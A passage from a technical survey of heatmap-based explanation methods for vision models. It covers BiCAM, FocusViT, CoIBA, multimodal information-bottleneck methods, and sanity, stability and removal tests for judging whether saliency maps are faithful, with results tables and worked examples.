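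In the example with two patches, g is 1. At the ordinary temperature of 1, BiCAM gives 0.9 and 0.3, which are the exact contributions. At a temperature of 2, the attention weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and both patches get 0.75. The softened map is based on attention weights that the network didn't use. BiCAM also assigns evidence to the token where the class token picked it up, so it can still highlight the sky for information that came from the locomotive.

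Su and Luo tested faithfulness by blacking out the 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the lowest-ranked patch and once starting with the highest-ranked. The score is the area between the two performance curves, and a larger area indicates greater faithfulness. AG-CAM, an earlier method, combines attention with gradients but keeps only positive evidence.

| Photographs | Attention rollout | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
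|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| PASCAL VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is small but consistent, though its lead in localisation is harder to interpret. On ImageNet, its intersection over union was 0.542 against 0.521 for AG-CAM, but only 59 percent of the area it marked lay on the object, compared with 83 percent for AG-CAM. Su and Luo scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as highlighted. If a signed map runs from −3 to 1, this scaling moves zero to 0.75, so patches that had no effect on the score are highlighted too. On VOC and COCO, they scored positive and negative values separately, which removed this problem, and BiCAM was still slightly ahead.

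The published settings favoured localisation over faithfulness. On VOC, using 8 blocks gave a higher intersection over union than using all 12 (0.370 against 0.284), but a lower faithfulness score (0.463 against 0.475). Raising the temperature to 3 increased faithfulness further, to 0.490, but reduced intersection over union to 0.206. Someone who wants to explain a classifier might therefore choose different settings.

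Su and Luo also used the ratio of positive to negative values to detect photographs that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Three kinds of attack raised the ratio, which separated altered from clean photographs with an average score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they measured the change from the clean version of the same photograph, and a system in use wouldn't have that clean version.

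FocusViT starts from nearly the same quantity as BiCAM. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Since o = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ, the gradient with respect to αⱼ is vⱼ · g, so the product is BiCAM's term at a temperature of 1. FocusViT then applies a ReLU within each head to discard evidence against the class, and it gives more weight to heads with larger gradients. It uses faithfulness on a validation set to determine which early blocks to skip, whereas BiCAM always uses the last two thirds of the blocks.

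The FocusViT paper's formula uses the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy, evidence for the class lowers the loss, so implementing the formula literally would discard the supporting evidence and keep the rest. The gradient's sign is worth checking in any implementation.

Ali and colleagues tested FocusViT on five sets of photographs. On all five, its maps had the highest correlation with the effect of changing the image, but the correlations were low. FocusViT reached 0.035 on flowers, compared with 0.029 for Grad-CAM, and 0.050 on indoor scenes, compared with 0.021. Only Caltech-101 gave a clearly larger value, 0.156 compared with 0.009. These results support FocusViT over Grad-CAM, but they are weak evidence that either method's maps are faithful.

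### CoIBA: one mask for several layers

IBA adds noise to patch tokens at an earlier layer, so it can work without their gradients at the last block. But its map depends on which layer is used, so CoIBA, a method by Hong and colleagues, applies the same mask at several layers, from the 4th to the 12th in ViT-B/16.

The mask has one λ per patch, so CoIBA fits 196 values instead of one for each of the 150,528 activations. Hong and colleagues use the same λ for all 768 numbers in a token because the same position in the vector can represent different features in different layers. At each chosen layer after the first, the signal already includes the effects of noise added at the earlier ones.

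CoIBA keeps cross-entropy as its class loss. In principle, each layer needs its own β, because the layers carry different amounts of information. Hong and colleagues instead use a single β on the information at the first chosen layer. They argue that this layer's information is at least as large as the average over the later ones, since each round of noise destroys information. That is plausible, but the data processing inequality alone doesn't guarantee it. A later layer can amplify noise from an earlier one, and neighbouring layers then share more information because they share that noise.

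The main paper sets β to 1. A table of settings in the supplement by Hong and colleagues lists 10, which is probably a mistake, because the same supplement reports much lower accuracy at that value. With β = 1, ViT-B gave the correct class for 98.8 percent of the photographs it had originally classified correctly and 88.8 percent of those it had got wrong. With β = 10, these figures fell to 15.2 and 13.4 percent.

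Hong and colleagues compared the methods on 6,000 ImageNet photographs using deletion, where a lower score is better, and insertion, where a higher score is better.

| Network | Measure | IBA | CoIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Deletion | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Insertion | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| Swin-B | Deletion | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| Swin-B | Insertion | 52.8 | 54.8 |

The improvement is clear on ViT-B and smaller on Swin. CoIBA also did much better on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose distinguishing parts are known. It scored 98.2 for matching parts to the right class when a picture combined parts from different classes, compared with 71.7 for IBA. IBA was slightly better at identifying which parts were enough for the prediction. A larger share of the brightness in IBA's heatmaps also fell on the marked objects with ViT-B, but not with DeiT-B, a similar network trained differently.

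CoIBA guarantees that the network doesn't need the dark patches at any of the chosen layers, provided the prediction is preserved. This guarantee applies to the tokens from the fourth layer onwards. By then, three rounds of attention have mixed information between patches, so information from a dark patch may reach the classifier through a bright one.

### Bottlenecks for images and text

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so it has no class loss. It turns a photograph and a caption into two vectors, called embeddings, and compares their directions. M2IB, the version of IBA for CLIP, uses the caption's embedding as its target instead. It adds noise to the photograph's tokens while keeping the photograph's embedding close to the caption's. To make a map of the words, it adds noise to the caption and uses the photograph as the target.

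The same approach works for any model with a shared embedding space. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* also applied it to ImageBind, which covers six kinds of data. M2IB and two successors differ in how they treat the target and β.

| Method | What replaces the class loss | β |
|---|---|---|
| M2IB | Match between the noisy embedding and its partner's embedding | Needs tuning; the standard setting is 0.1 |
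| Narrowing bottleneck | The same match, followed as the bottleneck opens | None |
| TIB | The same match, weighted by the estimated reliability of the pair | 0.1, or none in one variant |

The narrowing bottleneck of Zhu and colleagues doesn't need β because it covers a range of compromises between information and prediction instead of choosing one. Huang and colleagues explain that the information passing through rises steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1. The method adds up each feature's effect along this whole path, much as integrated gradients does. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, the feature scores provably add up to the information lost. The survey also reports that the method improved the maps of text by nearly 59 percent over earlier methods and ran about 64 percent faster.

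TIB, from November 2026, keeps the noise and uses a variance σ² to measure how unreliable each pair is. Leaving out a factor that stabilises training, it minimises:

(d/2) ln σ² − match/σ² + β × information loss

Here d is the length of the embedding. If σ² rises from 1 to 4, the match counts for a quarter as much, while the penalty on information stays the same. The first term grows with σ², which keeps the fit from treating every pair as unreliable.

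Huang and colleagues tested the methods on RefCOCO, a set of captioned photographs with outlines of the objects the captions describe. They used the original captions and versions with deliberate errors. The table gives the mean intersection over union in percent.

| Caption | Grad-CAM | M2IB | Narrowing bottleneck | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 8.9 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| With errors introduced | 5.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

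TIB does best on both, although all the overlaps are low. On another dataset, M2IB did better when the researchers removed the words that each map ranked as unimportant. The loss of confidence was 0.90 with M2IB and 1.10 with TIB. TIB was less sensitive to β than the other methods. Its variant without β also beat the narrowing bottleneck, but that variant loses the strict guarantee because the amount of noise can carry information about the photograph.

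Dimming the heatmap when a caption is unreliable can also hide a model's mistakes. If CLIP matches a photograph of empty railway track to the caption "a train", an engineer needs to see that the rails caused the match, but a method that treats the pair as unreliable may leave the rails dark.

### Comparing transformers with convolutional networks

Jia, Zhao and Li tested explanations of four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026). Two were convolutional networks (a ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121) and two were transformers (Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny). They trained each network three times on images 64 pixels wide, with nine classes. They used attention rollout to explain ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three.

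The maps' deletion scores are lower when removing the brightest pixels damages the prediction faster. The first row of the table averages 594 tests per network over the three training runs, and the other rows use one run per network.

| | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM or rollout, pixels set to zero | 0.495 | 0.525 | 0.432 | 0.211 |
| Random order, pixels set to zero | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
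| RISE, pixels set to zero | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM or rollout, pixels blurred | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.693 |

In the first row, both the network and the explanation method differ, so the ViT's better score doesn't show that it is easier to explain. To separate the two effects, Jia and colleagues used RISE on all four networks. RISE runs a network on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that preserve the prediction. The networks then scored almost the same, so most of the original gap came from the explanation methods. Differences in accuracy don't explain the gap, because the order of the networks stayed the same on 140 pictures that all four classified correctly.

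They also compared the methods on the same network, a ViT-Tiny. Rollout scored 0.211, the attention weights of the last block alone 0.367, and Grad-CAM 0.492, which is no better than a random order. The last score may be a poor measure of Grad-CAM, though, because the map in their example is blank. A Grad-CAM map comes out blank when a program computes it from the patch tokens after the last block, and ranking the pixels of a blank map gives an arbitrary order.

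Rollout also had the advantage of higher resolution. ViT-Tiny had a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, while Swin's last grid had 2 by 2 cells, and standard versions of the two convolutional networks shrink a picture by the same factor as Swin. A map with four cells is too coarse to locate a small defect, however accurate its weights are. Grad-CAM would need a larger picture or a finer layer for a fair comparison.

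The ranking also depended on how the researchers removed pixels. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet-18 did best and ViT-Tiny lost its advantage. Zero is the background value on a wafer map, so setting a defect's pixels to zero removes it completely, while blurring may leave enough of a compact defect for the network to recognise.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the method should depend on how a network produces its answer. They recommend Grad-CAM for networks that end in a grid, including Swin, and rollout for those with a class token. The wafer results only weakly support this, because Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order on Swin. The researchers also tested the networks on photographs of manufactured objects, training each network once. There, Grad-CAM scored better than RISE on all three networks that end in a grid. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had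 the worst deletion score of the four networks, 0.770, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. However, ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped most with the marked defects, with an intersection over union of 0.244, compared with 0.141 for the next best network.

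## Checking how the map responds to changes in the network and the image

A heatmap should change when the network's weights change a lot, and stay nearly the same when the image changes too little for anyone to see. An engineer can test both without knowing what the correct map looks like.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing useful. One test randomises the weights.

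1. Compute the map for a photograph on the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers, as in a new, untrained network, and compute the map for the same class again.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, and continue in this way to the first layer.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

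The other test trains a second network of the same design on the same photographs with the labels assigned at random. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If the two networks' maps for the class "train" look alike, the maps can't show what either network learned about trains.

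Two measures of similarity between maps are common. Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of pixels by brightness. It is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two maps in small windows, and is 1 for identical maps.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the weights became random, and with shuffled labels they broke into disconnected patches. Guided Grad-CAM failed, and so did guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. On Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

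However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that SSIM compared windows only 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged coarse map is almost flat within them. Ignoring the sign of a map's values also affects the result. The signed maps of integrated gradients lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately, while the unsigned maps still showed the outline of a bird.

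Schulz and colleagues ran the weight test on IBA with 200 ImageNet photographs. Randomising the final layer alone lowered the mean SSIM by about 0.4, so IBA's maps depend on that layer. Because IBA's maps vary slightly from run to run, a repeat of the test should also compare two runs on the unchanged network. Once the randomisation reaches layers before the bottleneck, the stored means and variances no longer fit the activations and need to be re-estimated.

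### Recent results for Grad-CAM and its variants

*FedXCrop* (2026) gives the rank correlations at each stage for a network that detects crop diseases, averaged over 40 photographs from four apple classes.

| Randomised layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

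SmoothGrad's map barely changed when the classifier was randomized, so the image and the earlier layers must determine much of it. Grad-CAM's map changed sooner, but it also kept some resemblance to the original until the middle layers were random.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the test on 565 ImageNet photographs, with random weights in every convolutional and linear layer. The correlation with the original map for Grad-CAM was −0.01 on VGG-16 and 0.02 on ResNet-50. For LayerCAM it was −0.01 and 0.27, and for Grad-CAM++ it was 0.18 and −0.50. Grad-CAM++ doesn't clearly pass on ResNet-50, because a map unrelated to the original would score near zero. The −0.50 means that the new map partly reversed the original, so something about the image still shaped both maps.

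### Why Guided Grad-CAM behaves like an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that applies one convolutional layer and a ReLU, then sums the outputs. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's nearby positions are active.

Even an untrained filter can produce gradients that mark an edge. For example, a filter with random weights −1, 2 and −0.5 slides along a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, which continues at the same levels on both sides. The filter's output is 0.5 in the dark part and 2.5 in the bright part, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. At the last dark pixel the output is −1 + 2 − 2.5 = −1.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The gradients of the summed ReLU outputs with respect to the six pixels are 0.5, 1.5, −1.5,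 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which differ from 0.5 only around the edge.

In a deep network with random weights, the ordinary gradient adds up positive and negative contributions from many paths and looks like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative contributions at every ReLU, so fewer cancel, which probably explains why the edges survive. Adebayo and colleagues also cite theoretical work that found the method partly reconstructs its input.

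Guided Grad-CAM takes its detail from this edge image. Randomising the weights can change which region is bright, but the fine pattern inside the region comes from the photograph.

### How the images and the task affect the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. If a photograph has one object in the centre, a random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to that object. Their maps will then look alike even if the method is accurate for both networks.

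They therefore built a task in which the correct map was known. Each image joined two small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes including espresso and the other from a group of five including baboon. The label was always the object from the espresso group. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77 percent accuracy.

For an image of an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation on the network trained on the pairs highlighted only the espresso. It highlighted both halves on a ResNet-18 with random weights and on one not trained on the pairs. Plain gradients gave the same result, so the test no longer separated the two methods. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

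Their evidence consists of example maps, and they didn't test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. The maps show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it is reliable on ordinary photographs. When a photograph has only one visible object, a map that mostly traces that object will look right whatever the network has learned.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that a method can improve its score by being noisier, which is a problem when the scores are used to rank methods. Pure noise gets a nearly perfect score because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity.

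They also showed that a faithful map should often keep some resemblance to the original when the last layers are randomised, because the earlier feature maps stay intact and strong activations usually still contribute more than weak ones. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3 percent. In the earlier network with one map for windows and one for tarmac, both activations in the top right cell were zero, so CAM leaves that cell at zero whatever the classifier's weights are.

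Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should barely change in that case. Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.39 after the crop network lost its classifier is therefore not necessarily a fault.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to answer yes or no: does the map respond to the weights at all?

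### What a pass proves

A map can pass this test without showing which parts of the image the network used, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the photograph with the output would pass.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes both checks as necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passes both, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights parts of the image that their masked VGG could not use.

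The scores also seem to be a poor measure of how good a Grad-CAM map is. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes and chose three of the sets for testing. For each network and set, they examined ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 percent. Grad-CAM's similarity after randomisation was zero or very small at every stage, and they conclude that these scores are unsuitable for evaluating Grad-CAM.

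### Why a map can change when the prediction doesn't

Suppose a class score is the larger of two activations in separate feature maps, one for windows on the left of the photograph and one for rails on the right. The activations are 1.00 and 0.99, so the score is 1.00. The gradient is 1 for the windows and 0 for the rails, so Grad-CAM highlights only the left side. If faint noise raises the rail activation to 1.01, the score rises by 1 percent, but the gradients swap and Grad-CAM highlights only the right side.

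ReLUs cause similar jumps when a small change switches them on or off. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that gradients can differ sharply between images that people cannot tell apart and that the network classifies the same way. The division in Grad-CAM++'s formula can cause more jumps after tiny changes in the image or the weights, according to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026).

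A plain CAM has fixed weights, so its gradients can't change abruptly. But the score determines only the mean of the map. For example, CAMs with values 8, 0, −2, −2 and 4, 4, −2, −2 give the same score, so activations can move between cells without affecting the prediction.

### Measuring stability with noise and shifts

You can test a map with noise by adding a small random number to every pixel, checking that the class and its probability have stayed about the same, and computing the map again. For pixels that run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is too faint to see. Several draws of noise are better than one, because a single draw may miss an abrupt change in the map.

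Besides SSIM and rank correlation, a useful measure is the intersection over union of the brightest 10 percent of pixels in each map. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.05 by chance.

Shifts need an extra step because the map should move with the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) compares the map of the transformed image with the transformed version of the original map. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) rotates mammograms by 50 degrees, then rotates the resulting maps back before comparing them with the original maps. It also compares maps at different X-ray doses, a change that hospitals would encounter in practice.

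The size of the shift matters when the map is coarse. On a 7 by 7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide, shifting the image by 32 pixels moves the pattern by one whole cell, but shifting it by 16 pixels splits the pattern between two cells. This split changes the map even if the network treats the original and shifted images consistently.

### How stable the maps are

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 184 images and recorded the largest change in each map. This measure normally divides the change by the size of the original map, so a score of 1 means that the change is as large as the map itself. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM++ and a version of Grad-CAM for vision transformers scored between 0.91 and 1.09, and the noise reordered the pixels in their maps almost arbitrarily.

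Such changes matter most when someone acts on the maps. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) use Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients to find the lesion in skin photographs, so they can repaint the skin around it in the training images. They first recompute each map under faint noise and use the SSIM between the versions to set how strongly they edit the photograph. They argue that if the highlighted region moves, the map reflects a fragile shortcut rather than the lesion.

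Stability depends partly on the network. Göller and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's sensitivity to small changes rose strongly with accuracy on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and was highest on VGG-16. It was lowest on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where it rose only late in training. They write in their abstract that sensitivity fell in the two newer networks, which doesn't match these results. The maps on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also became more concentrated during training, which may explain part of the rise, because a small bright patch affects the sensitivity score more when it moves.

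A high stability score doesn't by itself make a map good, because a map that is the same for every image scores perfectly, as *Explaining AI-Image Detection* points out. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) tested eight ways of turning program files into pictures, with 50 pictures for each, and found that the stability ranking was nearly the reverse of the faithfulness ranking. The format with the most faithful Grad-CAM maps ranked seventh for stability.

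Some published scores also measure something different. *CF-CAM* (2025) ranks Grad-CAM as less robust than Grad-CAM++, but it adds noise to the gradients, not to the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) distinguishes stability relative to the change in the image from stability relative to the change in the network's output. Training networks on deliberately altered images made gradient maps more stable relative to the image change but could make them less stable relative to the output change.

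A stronger option is to guarantee that small changes to the image cannot alter the map. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this for changes below a certain size by combining maps from noisy copies of the image. A certified map can still be unfaithful, because the guarantee covers only its stability.

Small changes to the weights are worth testing too. *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* describes adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every trained weight. Grad-CAM's brightest pixels stayed largely in place on VGG-16, but on a shallow network the overlap between the brightest pixels before and after the noise was only about 0.06, which is close to chance. Low overlap counts against the map only if the noise left the network's predictions unchanged.

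People can also alter a network so that its Grad-CAM maps mislead.

### A checklist

These checks should keep the class, layer and settings fixed, use at least a few dozen photographs, and count blank maps separately. The pixel-shuffling test comes from *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

| What to vary | What should cause concern |
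|---|---|
| Nothing: run the method twice | The maps differ about as much as they do in the tests below |
| All weights, from the last layer to the first | The map still resembles the original when the whole network is random |
| Training labels, shuffled | The map highlights the same regions as before |
| The photograph's pixels, shuffled | The map barely changes |
| Faint noise, in several draws | The prediction holds but the brightest region moves |
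| Position, by one whole cell | The prediction holds but the map doesn't move with the picture |
| Brightness, dose or camera, within the normal range | The prediction holds but the map supports a different explanation |

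## Testing whether the highlighted regions drove the prediction

Removal tests try to measure whether the bright regions mattered to the prediction, which randomisation and stability checks do not settle. If a network recognised a train by the rails, covering the rails should lower the probability of "train" more than covering an equal area of sky.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two best-known removal tests, deletion and insertion, along with a masking method also called RISE.

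Deletion starts with the whole photograph and removes pixels in order of their brightness on the heatmap, brightest first. After each step, the network classifies what is left. The score is the area under the curve of the class's probability against the share of pixels removed. A lower score is better, because an early fall in probability means that the brightest pixels mattered. Insertion starts with an empty canvas or a blurred copy of the photograph and adds the brightest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

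Both tests need a filler for the missing pixels. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because an oval patch of pixels revealed on a plain canvas could look like a balloon and raise the score for the wrong class. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

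Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same filler and the same curve length. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop the curve after 3.6, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels.

### Degradation in both orders

Schulz and colleagues tested IBA with a related measure, which removes square tiles and runs in both directions.

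1. Divide the photograph into tiles, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and rank them by the sum of the map's values in each.
2. Replace the highest-ranked tile with a constant colour, record the probability of the class, and continue until no tile is left.
3. Start again from the intact photograph and remove the lowest-ranked tile first.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that 1 is the network's average on intact photographs and 0 its average on fully covered ones. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.1, a probability of 0.38 becomes 0.4.
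5. Compute the area between the two curves.

Removing the most relevant tiles first favors maps that highlight the tiles whose removal disrupts the network fastest. These tiles may hold little meaningful evidence, because networks can react strongly to small changes. Removing the least relevant tiles first favors maps that highlight a region that is enough for the prediction.

Suppose a photograph has only four tiles, with these rescaled probabilities:

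| Tiles removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. The first curve's average heights over the four steps are 0.7, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so its area is 1.2/4 = 0.3. The second curve's average heights are 0.975, 0.925, 0.75 and 0.3, so its area is 2.95/4 = 0.7375. The degradation score is the difference between the areas, 0.7375 − 0.3 = 0.4375.

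The bottom row, read from right to left, is an insertion curve. The value is 0.6 with only the most relevant tile in place, 0.9 with two tiles, and so on. If both tests use the same filler, the degradation score is insertion minus deletion. A random ranking scores zero on average, because it produces the same average curve in both directions. Deletion alone has no such reference point, so a deletion score of 0.3 could be excellent for one network and no better than chance for another.

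### Sensitivity-n and occlusion

Deletion and degradation use only the order of the regions, so a map that gives one tile 100 times the value of the next scores the same as one that gives it twice the value. Sensitivity-n also tests the values. A program sets n randomly chosen pixels to zero, adds up the map's values at those pixels and records how far the class score falls. After many random draws, it computes the correlation between the sums and the falls:

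corr( Σᵢ Rᵢ , S(x) − S(x without the n pixels) )

Here Rᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, and the sum runs over the removed pixels. If the class score is a plain sum of the regions' contributions, a map of the exact contributions has a correlation of 1.

Most networks aren't that simple. Suppose two of four tiles each show a locomotive, and either locomotive is enough for the full "train" score. With n = 2, there are six possible pairs of tiles to remove, and the score falls only when both locomotive tiles are removed. A map that divides the relevance equally between those two tiles has a correlation of 0.77, the highest possible here. A map that assigns it all to one of them gets 0.45. The better map scores higher, but a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a map is wrong.

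Schulz and colleagues ran Sensitivity-n on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 100 random draws for each n. When they removed single pixels, all methods scored below about 0.1 and were hard to tell apart. Removing tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised the scores to around 0.3, and IBA scored highest on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16 whenever more than 2 percent of the pixels were removed.

The occlusion test that Grad-CAM's developers ran in 2016 was simpler, since it covered one patch at a time. Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so they carried some information about which patches mattered, but not much. The occlusion maps are also an imperfect reference. In the photograph with two locomotives, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so an occlusion map gives both zero.

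### Grad-CAM against IBA in 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with Grad-CAM and other methods on the ImageNet validation photographs. The last column of the table shows results from a localisation test on 11,849 photographs in which the object's bounding box covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the map's n brightest pixels that fall inside it.

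| Method, on ResNet-50 | Degradation, 8 × 8 tiles | Degradation, 14 × 14 tiles | Top pixels inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.388 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.465 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.468 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.620 |

IBA leads by a large margin in localisation, but in degradation it scores only 0.036 above Grad-CAM and 0.007 above Guided Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM overtakes it with the larger tiles. IBA's degradation lead over Grad-CAM is wider on VGG-16, where it scores 0.582 against 0.510.

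The small lead is also weak evidence because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's β, learning rate, smoothing and number of steps to maximise the degradation score, but ran the other methods with the settings their authors had suggested. The localisation result is less affected, since the tuning didn't use the boxes.

IBA also uses a much earlier layer than Grad-CAM, and the finer grid there helps it fit a small box. But it has to account for more of the network, and Grad-CAM only for the pooling and the final linear layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) criticizes such comparisons because some methods solve a much easier problem than others, and proposes comparing methods at the same depth.

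Guided backpropagation scored 0.491 on the degradation test, within 0.05 of Grad-CAM, even though its maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. Marking the edges of objects is apparently enough to do well on ordinary photographs, so relying on degradation alone is risky.

### The network has never seen a photograph full of holes

Removal tests treat a fall in probability as a sign of lost evidence, but the probability may also fall because the altered photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. A few dozen grey squares create hundreds of sharp edges, and the network's response to those edges is weak evidence of what it used in the intact image.

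To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common colour. They therefore knew exactly which pixels were evidence for and against each answer. In a second version, they added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the counting layers at random, to imitate a trained network's unpredictable reaction to strange inputs.

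They then ranked a set of heatmap methods twice, once by how closely their maps matched the true answer and once by a removal test. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Network reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, insertion's ranking of the methods was unrelated to the true ranking. Sensitivity-n was the most reliable. Even in the network that didn't react to them, insertion and deletion often ranked the methods in the wrong order, so unfamiliar inputs can't be their only problem. The exact correlations probably don't carry over to networks trained on photographs, which are very different from a colour counter.

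### What the filler did in a breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested several fillers on the same medical classifier, a vision transformer that reads a scan slice by slice. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 of them for testing.

They removed patches in steps of 5 percent, using four methods. Three methods filled the removed patches with black (ten standard deviations below the mean intensity), white (ten above it) or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the removed patches out of the transformer's attention calculation. Gradient attention rollout, which appears in the table of deletion scores below, adds gradients to attention rollout to make the map specific to a class.

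| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's score barely changes from column to column, while the random order's score changes a lot. With black patches, the classifier loses confidence almost equally fast wherever they are placed, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than chance. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than chance. Testing only with black patches and no random control would have made Grad-CAM's score of 0.347 look respectable, even though a random order scores nearly the same.

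In this table, changing the filler alters the ranking of methods only modestly, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on it. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap first place, but the differences are well within the confidence intervals, and HiResCAM always ranks below both. The filler mattered more in the wafer tests by Jia and colleagues, where it changed which network came first.

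HiResCAM's weaker result doesn't contradict its proof, which doesn't cover transformers like this one.

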